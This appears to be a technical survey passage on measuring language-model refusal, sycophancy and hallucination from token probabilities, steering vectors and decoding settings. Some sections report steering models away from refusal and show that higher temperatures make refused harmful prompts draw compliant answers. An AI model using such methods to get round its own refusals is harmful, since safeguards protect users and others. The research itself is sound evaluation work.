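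In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) compared sampling with first-token scores as ways to detect toxic prompts from a model's tendency to refuse them. They sampled 100 Llama 2 responses to each of 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts and counted those that began with a refusal phrase. They also proposed summing the first-token probabilities of refusal tokens, but in the tests they used the logit of one token at a time.

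| Score | Best accuracy | Toxic prompts detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in 1 sample | 78.0% | 0% |
| Refusals in 10 samples | 81.0% | 0% |
| Refusals in 100 samples | 80.5% | 0% |
| Logit of "Sorry" | 81.0% | 9% |
| Logit of "Cannot" | 75.5% | 13% |
| Logit of "I" | 78.5% | 31% |

The logit of "Sorry" was as accurate as sampling 100 responses, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Sampling did badly at low false-alarm rates because some benign prompts apparently drew a refusal in all 100 samples, and no toxic prompt could score higher than that. The last column is imprecise, though, because 1% of 100 benign prompts is a single prompt.

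These results are for detecting toxic prompts, not for estimating refusal rates. Hu and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a prompt's refusal probability and its logit for "Sorry". When they split the prompts at the median of each measure, the two classifications agreed on 86% of prompts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That is enough to sort prompts roughly, but not to estimate a refusal rate from a logit. Llama 2 also rarely begins a refusal with "Sorry". The chat version that Qi and colleagues tested nearly always began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A token can therefore be a good warning sign even if few refusals begin with it.

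### Trained refusal tokens

Developers can also train a model to signal its behavior with the first token. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on responses in which every refusal began with a new refuse token and every other response began with a new respond token. The user can then set a probability threshold, and the program emits the refuse token whenever the token's probability exceeds it.

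They tested the model on 1,379 queries, 1,000 of which it was supposed to refuse, and had a larger model judge the responses.

| First token | Judged refusals | Judged answers | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse token | 1,019 | 29 | 97.2% |
| Respond token | 46 | 277 | 14.2% |

So v₁ was 0.972 and v₀ was 0.142. The refuse token began 76.4% of these responses, close to the refusal rate of 77.7%. The token and the verdict disagreed on 5.5% of responses, but the two kinds of disagreement partly canceled out. They might not cancel after an intervention. If both averages stayed the same, moving 50 percentage points of probability from the refuse token to the respond token would lower the refusal rate by only about 41 points.

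Many of the 29 answers after a refuse token were responses to requests that treated the model as a person, such as a request for its opinion on climate change. The model said that it had no opinions and then summarized the scientific consensus. The judge may have mislabeled some of the 29. When Jain and colleagues labeled 150 responses by hand, they found that the judge got 13 wrong, and 12 of those were qualified answers that their rubric counted as refusals.

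The probability of the refuse token was less reliable than the token itself. Its calibration error for whole responses, the average gap between predicted and observed refusal rates, was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple rescaling lowered the error to 0.23.

In another version, the model had a separate refuse token for each of five reasons for refusing. Blocking one of these tokens generally reduced the matching kind of refusal. It worked poorly for requests that treated the model as a person, because the model often produced one of the other refuse tokens and refused anyway. Measuring only the blocked token would have suggested that these refusals had disappeared.

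The tokens were still useful for searching through settings. Jain and colleagues chose thresholds for two of the five categories using only the first token, then judged full responses. Refusals rose from 85.2% to 90.1% in one category and from 85.6% to 93.6% in the other, while refusals of queries the model should have answered rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

### A procedure for choosing the set

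A researcher can choose a set more safely by starting from full responses. They first divide the prompts into one group for choosing the set and another for testing it. For the first group, they sample responses from both the original and the changed model, using the decoding settings that matter in practice, and record each response's opening words and the judge's verdict. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 responses from each model.

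| Opening | Original model: responses | Of which refusals | Changed model: responses | Of which refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't" or "I cannot" | 400 | 392 | 150 | 147 |
| "I" and anything else | 150 | 3 | 200 | 4 |
| "Sorry" | 50 | 45 | 20 | 18 |
| "Unfortunately" | 20 | 19 | 180 | 171 |
| Anything else | 380 | 11 | 450 | 13 |
| Total | 1,000 | 470 | 1,000 | 353 |

The refusal rate falls by 11.7 points. Tracking only "I" gives an estimated fall of 20 points, and tracking "I can't", "I cannot" and "Sorry" gives an estimate of 28. Adding "Unfortunately" to the longer set brings the estimate to 12, very close to the actual fall. Someone who sampled only from the original model would probably have left out "Unfortunately", because it began just 2% of that model's responses.

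The researcher should combine spelling variants and extend any opening that leads to both outcomes, as the table does with "I". The openings must not overlap, because including both "I" and "I can't" would count some responses twice. If an opening has only 25 responses, half of them refusals, its estimated refusal rate has a standard error of 10 percentage points. When an important opening is too rare to judge from the samples, the researcher can force it and sample continuations, as Kazei did with "As".

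The next step is to compute s for both models on the held-out prompts and compare the change in s with the change in judged refusals. Using new prompts matters because a token set chosen from many candidates will look better on the responses used to choose it. It is also worth estimating v₁ and v₀ separately for different kinds of prompts, such as those the original model refused and those it answered. AUROC is worth adding only if the researcher needs to predict which prompts the model will refuse.

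The researcher should check the token set again after applying a new intervention or a much stronger version of the old one. A few hundred judged responses from the changed model are usually enough to reveal a large shift in v₁ or v₀, since 200 responses give a standard error of at most 3.5 points for the overall refusal rate. If v₁ has fallen from 97% to 60%, for example, the old set no longer measures refusal well, and the researcher should choose a new one or rely on the judged rate.

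## Do effects measured on one answer token carry over to free text?

Instead of working out which openings signal a behavior, researchers can write the possible answers into the prompt. To measure flattery, they might state a user's opinion, offer answer (A), which agrees with it, and answer (B), which doesn't, and tell the model to reply with one letter. If z₊ is the logit of the letter that stands for the behavior and z₋ is the logit of the other letter, the usual score is either the logit difference z₊ − z₋ or the probability of the first letter when only these two count:

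π = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋))

When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, that letter is the whole answer, so each letter's continuation value is 0 or 1 and no sampling is necessary. Applying the result to free text requires assuming that the model's written answer matches its most probable letter, and that the model behaves the same way when the prompt offers no options. Researchers tested both assumptions in 2024 and found that both often failed.

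### Letters and written answers

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six chat models multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys. They recorded which option letter had the highest probability as the first token. They then let the model write its answer by greedy decoding and used a trained classifier to identify the option it chose. In Llama 2 7B, the first-token option differed from the written answer on 66.2% of questions. The mismatch shrank with model size, to 13.3% in Llama 2 70B.

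Many of the mismatches came from refusals, and others arose because chat models often begin with a phrase such as "Sure". Like the logit difference, π can clearly favor one letter even when the model would almost never begin with either letter.

Details of the prompt also affected the letter probabilities more than the written answers. When the prompt contained a sample question that ended with "Answer: C", the most probable first letter in Llama 2 70B was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt instead told the model to start with a letter. With the sample question, the written answers were spread more evenly across the options, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the sample had mainly shifted the first-token probabilities.

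*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on MMLU, a test with four options per question, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Letter and written answer disagree | Accuracy by first-token letter | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
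| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

Gemma 7B did hardly better than guessing when scored by its letter probabilities, but it wrote the right answer to half the questions. It usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so the letter came later. Measuring the letter probabilities at the third token instead of the first made the results slightly more stable when the options changed order, but still less stable than the written answers.

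These models are old, and the mismatch was small in those that followed the format instruction well. A researcher can also check for it easily by adding up the probabilities of the option letters. If the sum is close to 1, the model is about to answer with a letter. The second assumption, that behavior stays the same without options, is harder to check and fails even in models that always answer with a letter.

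### Steering with and without answer options

Much of the evidence on the second assumption comes from contrastive activation addition (CAA), a common steering method. Its vector is again the difference between two average activations. One average covers multiple-choice questions followed by the answer that matches a behavior, and the other covers the same questions followed by the opposite answer.

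Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, used CAA to make Llama 2 7B more willing to accept changes to itself. They asked whether it would authorize a change to a more formal tone. The steered model chose "Yes" when the prompt listed the options "Yes" and "No", but when the prompt left them out, it wrote that it could not change its tone without proper authorization. This single example shows only that the two formats can produce different answers.

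Pres and colleagues also warn against judging an intervention by a single written response. They steered the same model toward short-term thinking and asked whether it would rather have a new car now or a better one in a year. The answer began "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the", and the steered model continued with "latter option". Steering appeared to have failed, although the next-token probabilities at that point were quite different from the original model's.

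| Model | Most probable next tokens |
|---|---|
| Original | "option" 38.7%, "latter" 30.7%, "wait" 13.9%, "better" 5% |
| Steered | "latter" 39%, "immediate" 39%, "shorter" 10%, "short" 6% |

In the steered model, words that point to the earlier car had a combined probability of about 56%, while none were among the original model's ten most probable tokens. Sampling from the steered model would therefore have produced a short-term continuation more often than not, although the one text the researchers looked at favored waiting. They could see the shift in one next-token distribution only because they looked at the word that settles the choice, several tokens into the answer.

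Raj (2026) ran a larger test in *How Far Can You Steer?*, using four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj built CAA vectors for seven behaviors and chose the layer and strength of each intervention by its effect on π, while limiting how much accuracy the model could lose on three standard tests. The gains in π were reliable, averaging 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for this selection and 12.4 points on new ones.

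Raj then tested three of the behaviors in free text, with 24 open-ended prompts each. Every model answered each prompt three times by greedy decoding, once steered away from the behavior, once unsteered and once steered toward it. Another language model, which was not given the steering condition, scored each response from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behavior.

| Behavior | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered toward |
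|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement) | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination (made-up claims) | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as the letter test predicted. Refusal fell when Raj steered away from it, but it did not rise when Raj steered toward it. The fall from 2.62 to 2.51 in the second case could easily be noise with so few prompts. Hallucination rose whichever way Raj steered, which suggests that both interventions made the answers somewhat less accurate in general.

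The scores are averages, not behavior rates. An average of 2 could mean that every response was mildly sycophantic or that half were extremely so and half not at all. Raj also did not check the judge against human ratings.

Some steered responses didn't stop within 4,096 tokens, a problem that a test of one answer letter can't detect. Raj dropped 12 of the 288 sets of three responses because at least one response in the set ran past that limit. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 8B, which failed to stop on 7 of its 24 refusal prompts when steered away from refusal and on 5 of its 24 hallucination prompts when steered toward hallucination.

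In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with published CAA vectors for the same three behaviors in Llama 2 7B and 13B. Three language models judged 918 free-text responses, and their scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 180. Steering toward refusal produced a large gain in the letter test but no increase in free text, where the average effect was −0.13 with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.18. Steering toward sycophancy lowered its score in the letter test by 0.48 but raised it in free text by 1.11. Hallucination rose in both tests.

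In both studies, steering toward refusal did not increase refusals in free text, but steering toward sycophancy worked. The sycophancy result of Gao and colleagues also shows that a letter test can miss a real effect as well as suggest a false one. Screening vectors with that test would have ruled out one that worked.

Steering can also change a model's choice of label slightly without changing the related behavior. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, steered Gemma 3 4B along a direction that separates gains and losses already settled from those still "on paper". The share of scenarios that the model labeled as settled, based on the probabilities of the two labels, rose from 14.0% to 19.8%. When the model instead wrote how much it would bet next, the median change in the bet was zero at every steering strength. Walsh and Barkett treat the label test only as a diagnostic,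 partly because some of its prompts accidentally contained the instruction twice.

### Steering the letter instead of the meaning

A letter test can mislead because the steering vector may act on the letter itself. Suppose a researcher builds a vector from examples in which "C" always means "expected behavior". The vector might make the model favor expected behavior or just the letter "C". The score would be the same in both cases as long as "C" keeps its meaning.

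Gao and colleagues separated the effect of the letter from the effect of its meaning by changing what the letters meant after building the vectors. They used NormBank, a dataset that labels behavior in a setting as taboo, normal or expected. Each vector pointed from one of these judgments to another and was built from questions where A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected. They then tested the same vectors on new questions where the letters were reassigned among the three judgments. The table shows how far steering shifted the model toward the letter the vector originally favored, and how far toward the meaning it was supposed to favor. Both are changes in the difference between two log probabilities, averaged over four models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

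| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift toward the original letter | Shift toward the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The vectors looked very effective when the letters had their original meanings. A shift of 4.63 multiplies the odds of the favored answer over its rival by about 100. When every letter had a new meaning (last row), the vectors still pushed the model strongly toward the old letter, which moved it slightly away from the intended answer.

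The effect also depended on where the vectors were computed. Gao and colleagues had computed them at the last position before the answer, after the model had read the options. Vectors computed at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, had almost no effect on the letters. The part of each vector that most directly influenced the letter logits made up 15.4% of its squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect. Removing this part did not make the steering follow the meaning any better, so it had not been masking a stronger effect on meaning.

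The result does not hold everywhere. A larger version of the test also reordered the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers. In that version, the vectors in Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the letter. On another dataset, where the model rates actions as bad, OK or good, the vectors followed the meaning more closely under all five rearrangements. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a mixed effect in a different setup. When the researchers swapped the output labels, the unedited models followed the new meanings, but the steering effect did not reverse, and part of it stayed with the old label.

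A researcher can guard against this by pairing each meaning with each letter equally often, both when building the vector and when testing it. Raj counted the answer that matched the behavior, whichever letter it had, so a general preference for "A" or "B" would not explain the gains in that study or the failure to increase refusals in free text.

### What the answer format changes

Part of the explanation may be that choosing a letter that stands for a refusal differs from refusing. A model that replies "B", where (B) reads "I can't help with that", has complied with the prompt by selecting an answer. The computation behind that selection may have little in common with the one that produces a refusal in conversation.

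Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, compared refusals on a multiple-choice safety benchmark with refusals on an open-ended version of the same questions. They sampled ten open-ended answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B. The model almost never refused the multiple-choice version of a question, even when it refused the open-ended version more than half the time. It also chose the correct option about as often on those questions as on ones it never refused in open-ended form. Its multiple-choice score therefore reflected what it knew and gave almost no information about how often it would refuse open-ended questions.

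The researchers then varied the parts of the standard prompt and tracked the token "I", which began 99.5% of this model's refusals to the open questions and only 1.7% of its other answers. When the prompt contained the options but no instruction on answer format, much of the tendency to refuse remained, and "I" had a probability of about 0.5 on questions that the model usually refused. Adding the usual instruction to reply with only a letter lowered this probability to about 0.05, a shift of about −2.9 in log-odds.

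Because the starting probabilities are so different, another intervention that shifts the log-odds of "I" equally in both formats would still change its probability by different amounts. The log-odds shift may also differ between formats, because different parts of the model may be involved.

To test this, Epifantsev and colleagues identified the attention heads that contributed most to the letter logits in Llama-3.1-8B. Each attention layer has several heads, which draw on earlier tokens separately. Disabling the top ten heads lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised the probability of "I" from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. This suggests that the process of selecting a letter partly suppresses refusal, although most of the suppression remained after the top ten heads were disabled. In Qwen3-8B,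 disabling the corresponding heads did not bring refusals back.

A model can also need a component to give a one-letter answer but not to give a written one. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. Each prompt showed two sample images that shared a pattern, such as small, large, small, and gave them a made-up name. The model had to choose which of two other images should have the same name. One repeated the pattern with new shapes, while the other reused the old shapes in a different pattern.

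The researchers used activation patching to measure how each attention head in Gemma-4-26B affected the logit difference between "A" and "B". A few heads accounted for nearly all the effect. When the researchers zeroed the outputs of the three heads that most supported the pattern, the model's direct answers fell to chance. With those heads still zeroed, the model chose the matching pattern 100% of the time when it could reason in writing before answering.

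The patching scores correctly identified heads that the direct answers depended on, but they were a poor guide to how the model answers after reasoning, where the collapse they implied did not occur. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the model reaches its answer by a separate route when it writes out its reasoning. That is plausible, because once the model has described the pattern in words, the final letter can depend on those words instead of on a comparison of the images.

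Disabling the heads lowered accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in colored grids, more than disabling three random heads did. So a one-token score can identify components that matter beyond the original task, but it doesn't show which ways of answering depend on them.

### Scoring long responses instead of letters

A natural remedy is to replace the two letters with two full responses. In an early attempt, Pres and colleagues collected 50 open-ended prompts for a behavior, each with one answer that showed the behavior and one that did not, and measured how steering changed the likelihood of both. The vector for short-term thinking lowered the likelihood of both the far-sighted and the short-term answers. A letter test that counts only two options would have recorded this as a success, because the likelihood of the far-sighted answers fell further. GPT-4 wrote the answers,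 so Llama 2 would not necessarily have given them.

*Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of long responses to decide where in a model to steer. For example, one prompt might ask for prose and the other for verse, each with a response in the requested style. Generative Causal Mediation (GCM) ranks attention heads by how much they influence the model's preference for one response over the other.

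GCM applies activation patching to these pairs. The researcher runs the model on the prose prompt and uses teacher forcing to compute the log probability of both responses. The researcher then patches in one attention head's output from the verse prompt and computes both log probabilities again. The head's score is the resulting change in the model's preference for verse:

score = [log p′(verse) − log p′(prose)] − [log p(verse) − log p(prose)]

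Here p and p′ are the probabilities before and after patching. Suppose the head adds 0.02 to the log probability of each token in a 100-token poem and has no effect on the prose. Its score is then 2, although its effect at any single position would be easy to overlook.

The researcher repeats this for every head, picks the highest-scoring heads and adds a steering vector to them while the model writes new responses. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tested a faster version that estimates the scores from gradients, and another that knocks out each head instead of replacing its output.

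They applied GCM to Qwen1.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and SOLAR-10.7B on three tasks: making the model refuse, making it less sycophantic and making it write in verse. A steered response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the top rating for the intended behavior, relevance and fluency. The judge agreed with a human on 82% to 95% of ratings, depending on the task. The success rates therefore come from generated text and don't depend on the head scores being right.

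Heads chosen by patching or by its gradient estimate gave an average success rate of 40% across all tasks, models and steering methods. The two baselines, which chose heads at random or with linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations), reached 27% to 34%. Knocking heads out worked worst, at 26%. The table shows the results for SOLAR-10.7B when the steering vector was a difference between average activations.

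| Task | Patching | Gradient estimate | Knockout | Better of the two baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 24% | 23% | 20% | 14% |
| Be less sycophantic | 79% | 78% | 70% | 71% |
| Write in verse | 46% | 46% | 21% | 15% |

These figures are low partly because each averages results from 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads, including poor ones. With the best settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time on every task in every model, except refusal in SOLAR.

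The choice of heads mattered most for verse. For sycophancy, steering a random 3% of the heads could succeed every time, so good results on that task are weak evidence for the ranking of heads. Steering all the heads worked as well as GCM on some tasks and models. On new datasets for the same tasks, success rates ranged from 10% to 30% for sycophancy, 40% to 80% for refusal and 20% to 80% for verse.

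### What a fixed pair of texts misses

Comparing the two kinds of response makes mathematical sense. Let R again be the behavior rate for one prompt, and let Δ log p(y) be the change that an intervention makes to the log probability of response y. If the change is small, then

change in log(R / (1 − R)) ≈ average of Δ log p(y) over responses with the behavior − average of Δ log p(y) over responses without it

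Both averages are over responses sampled from the original model. The formula holds because a small change in log p(y) changes p(y) by the same proportion. The first average is therefore the proportional change in R, and the second is the proportional change in 1 − R. If a model refuses 30% of the time, and an edit raises the log probability of its refusals by 0.14 on average and lowers the log probability of its other responses by 0.06 on average, the log-odds of refusal rise by 0.20 and the refusal rate goes up to about 34%.

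The GCM score has the same form, except that each average is over a single text. As a result, a head can get a high score without causing any additional refusals. For example, if the fixed refusal contains the word "cannot", a head that makes the model write "cannot" instead of "can't" gets a high score. This effect would cancel out over many sampled refusals, some with one word and some with the other. Using many pairs of prompts helps only if the wording varies in the same way across pairs.

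The contrasting text may also be something the model would never write. When a prompt asks for prose, a head could make a poem millions of times as likely without giving it a realistic chance of appearing. The formula gives such a text almost no weight, but the GCM score weights it as much as the likely response.

The summed score also doesn't show where the changes occur. A score of 2 could come from a large increase in the probability of one opening word that commits the model to verse, or from slight increases for 200 later words. The change to the opening word could turn many prose responses into verse. The later changes might turn almost none, because under teacher forcing the model is given the poem's earlier lines when it predicts the later ones, and by then it would probably continue in verse anyway.

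Finally, GCM scores heads one at a time but steers many of them together. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examines how components interact in activation patching and warns that ranking components by their individual effects misses mechanisms that only a search over combinations can find. For example, two heads that can each compensate for the other would both get low scores, even if changing both at once would change the whole response.

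## How do temperature and other decoding choices change the rate?

Most of the calculations so far assume sampling at a temperature of 1, but people often lower the temperature, exclude improbable tokens or decode greedily. Under these settings, the same change in logits can have a very different effect on the behavior rate.

### Temperature

Sampling at temperature T divides every logit by T before the softmax. The log-odds between tokens a and b, with logits z_a and z_b, are then (z_a − z_b)/T, so an intervention that adds δ to z_a shifts them by δ/T.

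Suppose a response has only two possible openers, one that always leads to a refusal and one that never does. The refusal rate then equals the probability of the refusal opener. The table shows the effect of a +2 shift in log-odds from two starting points, with log-odds measured at a temperature of 1.

| Decoding | From −4 to −2 | From −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 11.9% → 26.9% | 37.8% → 62.2% |
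| T = 1 | 1.8% → 11.9% | 26.9% → 73.1% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.03% → 1.8% | 11.9% → 88.1% |
| Greedy | 0% → 0% | 0% → 100% |

Lowering the temperature shrinks the effect when the opener stays improbable and enlarges it when the two openers are close in probability. Under greedy decoding, the rate changes only if the more probable opener changes, in which case it jumps between 0% and 100%.

These jumps occur for a single prompt, and averaging over prompts can hide them. If the prompts' log-odds are spread evenly between −5 and 5, a shift of +2 raises the average refusal rate from 50% to 70% under greedy decoding and from 50% to 69.5% at a temperature of 1. The two settings differ much more if all the prompts start on the same side of zero. With log-odds spread evenly between −5 and −2.5, the same shift raises the rate from 2.9% to 17.0% at a temperature of 1, but the greedy rate stays at 0%.

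Dividing the log-odds by T is exact for two tokens but not for a tracked set of tokens. Suppose three refusal openers each have a 20% probability and "Sure" has 40%. At a temperature of 1, the model opens with a refusal 60% of the time. At 0.5, each probability is squared and rescaled, so the refusal openers total 0.12 against 0.16 for "Sure", or 43%. Greedy decoding always picks "Sure". A behavior with many possible openings can therefore be the most common outcome in samples but never occur under greedy decoding.

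Temperature also applies to every later token, so the continuation values change with it. Rescaling the first-token probabilities to a new temperature but using continuation values measured at the old one gives the wrong rate, unless the first token alone determines whether the behavior occurs.

### Top-k and top-p

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Top-p keeps few tokens when the probability is concentrated on a few and many when it is spread out, whereas a fixed k can be too small at one step and too large at the next.

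Truncation creates a threshold. Suppose a two-way choice has probabilities of 0.93 and 0.07, and top-p is 0.9. The first token reaches 0.9 by itself, so the program never samples the second. If an intervention adds 0.6 to the second token's log-odds, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12. The program now needs both tokens to reach 0.9, so it samples the second 12% of the time.

In a two-way choice, top-p sampling keeps the less probable token only if its probability is above 1 − p. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists default top-p values of 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.9 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.95 for the Gemma 4 models tested. At temperature 1, the same shift of 0.6 has a different effect under each of these three settings.

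| Top-p | Second token sampled before | Second token sampled after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 12% |

Someone who compared an intervention across these models at their default settings could mistake a difference in top-p for a difference between the models.

When a program combines temperature with top-p, the order in which it applies them can change how often a token appears. In the earlier example, the two tokens have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. With a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.9, applying temperature first lowers the second token to 5.5%, and top-p then removes it. If the program applies top-p first, both tokens survive and the second one appears 5.5% of the time.

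### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole responses

Lowering the temperature favors probable tokens, so it is tempting to think that it favors probable responses in the same way. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this a common misconception and prove it false. They compare low-temperature sampling with the power distribution, which raises the probability of every whole response to a power α and rescales once:

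π(y) = p(y)^α / Z, where Z = Σ p(y′)^α over all responses y′

Sampling each token at temperature 1/α gives

q(y) = Πₜ [ p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)^α / Z(y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ], where Z(h) = Σₐ p(a | h)^α

The numerators are the same, because multiplying the powers of the token probabilities gives the power of their product, but the denominators differ. The power distribution divides every response's numerator by the same number, while token-level temperature divides it by the normalizers at the prefixes the response passes through. A normalizer is small where the model is uncertain about the next token, so token-level temperature favors responses that pass through uncertain positions, compared with the power distribution.

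*Sharpen Without Search* (Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tokens, *a* and *b*, and two-token responses. The first token is *a* with probability 0.6. After *a*, the next token is *a* with probability 0.9, and after *b* it is *a* with probability 0.5. The exponent is 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5.

| Response | Original model | Power distribution | Token-level temperature |
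|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 54% | 77.7% | 68.4% |
| ab | 6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| ba | 20% | 10.7% | 15.4% |
| bb | 20% | 10.7% | 15.4% |
| Begins with b | 40% | 21.3% | 30.8% |

At the first position, token-level temperature uses only the weights 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.4² = 0.16, which gives b a probability of 30.8%. The power distribution also depends on what can follow each token. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the power distribution multiplies each token's low-temperature weight by the sum of the α-th powers of the probabilities of all its continuations. This sum is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 after a and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after b. The weights become 0.295 and 0.08, so b's probability falls to 21.3%. The two methods match only at the last token, because nothing follows it.

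The gap can be enormous for real responses, because Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, show that it depends on the entropy of the whole continuation. In log-odds between two tokens, it equals α − 1 times the difference between the Rényi entropies of their continuations. (Rényi entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread.)

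In an invented example, a model refuses 20% of the time, always in the same words. The other 80% of the time, it opens with "Sure" and gives one of a million equally probable answers. At a temperature of 0.5, the refusal rate falls to 5.9%. Under the power distribution with an exponent of 2, it rises to 99.998%, because the refusal is far more probable than any single answer. Real refusals are also often worded more uniformly than answers.

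First-token probabilities at a temperature of 1 are enough to calculate the first-token probabilities at any other temperature. The effect of sharpening whole responses also depends on the continuations, so it can't be calculated from first-token probabilities alone. A researcher also can't convert a behavior rate from a temperature of 1 to a temperature of T by dividing its log-odds by T. In the two-token example, 26% of responses at a temperature of 1 end in b. Doubling the log-odds of that rate predicts 11.0% at a temperature of 0.5, but the actual rate is 16.2%.

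The distinction can matter for accuracy too. Potraghloo and colleagues tested a mathematics model already trained with reinforcement learning. Lowering its temperature from 1 to 0.25 left its accuracy on MATH500 at 47.1%. After they trained the model toward its own power distribution, its accuracy at a temperature of 1 rose by 4.4 points (95% interval 0.9 to 7.9). The training objective also included a term that favored token-level sharpening, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of the two operations.

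Top-k and top-p also distort the relative probabilities of whole responses, because they rescale at every step. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, found that versions that rescale once over whole texts performed worse in most settings with Pythia models.

### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often refusal verdicts change when only the decoding settings change. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts. They answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, with top-k and top-p switched off. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

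The table's second column shows how often the label of one response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the most common label among the five seeds. The other columns show the share of prompts for which the five labels were not all the same.

| Temperature | One response matches the five-seed verdict (Llama) | Mixed labels: Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 98.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
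| 0.3 | 95.1% | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

The agreement figures are somewhat inflated because the single response is one of the five that determine the verdict. The share of prompts with mixed labels depends on the number of seeds. A prompt that a model refuses 90% of the time has a 41% chance of mixed labels in five samples and a 65% chance in ten, so these shares are comparable between two studies only if both used the same number of samples per prompt.

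The number of labels also affects how many prompts have mixed labels. Across all 20 responses per prompt, an average of 24.9% of prompts had mixed labels. The average fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted it as refusal.

Less consistent verdicts don't imply a higher rate of compliance. The rate of full compliance was lowest, 3.0%, at a temperature of 1. Larsen suggests that some responses at this temperature may have been too incoherent to count as compliance. Increases on some prompts can also cancel out decreases on others in the average, although a user who sends one of those prompts still gets an unpredictable answer.

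Howard and colleagues tested higher temperatures. They gave seven models 2,650 prompts, about half of which the models were supposed to refuse, and recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding. They then sampled ten responses of up to 128 tokens per prompt at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. Three judge models voted on whether each response was a refusal.

At a temperature of 2, an average of 91.9% of responses to prompts that the models refused under greedy decoding were still coherent refusals, with a range of 84.0% to 97.9% across models and prompt collections. The chance of getting at least one non-refusal is higher in ten responses than in one. The table shows how often this happened in ten responses for four of the models, excluding incoherent responses.

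| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |

These figures cover only prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, so sampling could only lower the number of refusals among them. With sampling, the model may have refused some prompts that it had answered under greedy decoding, so the overall refusal rate could have changed by less than the 8.1% loss suggests.

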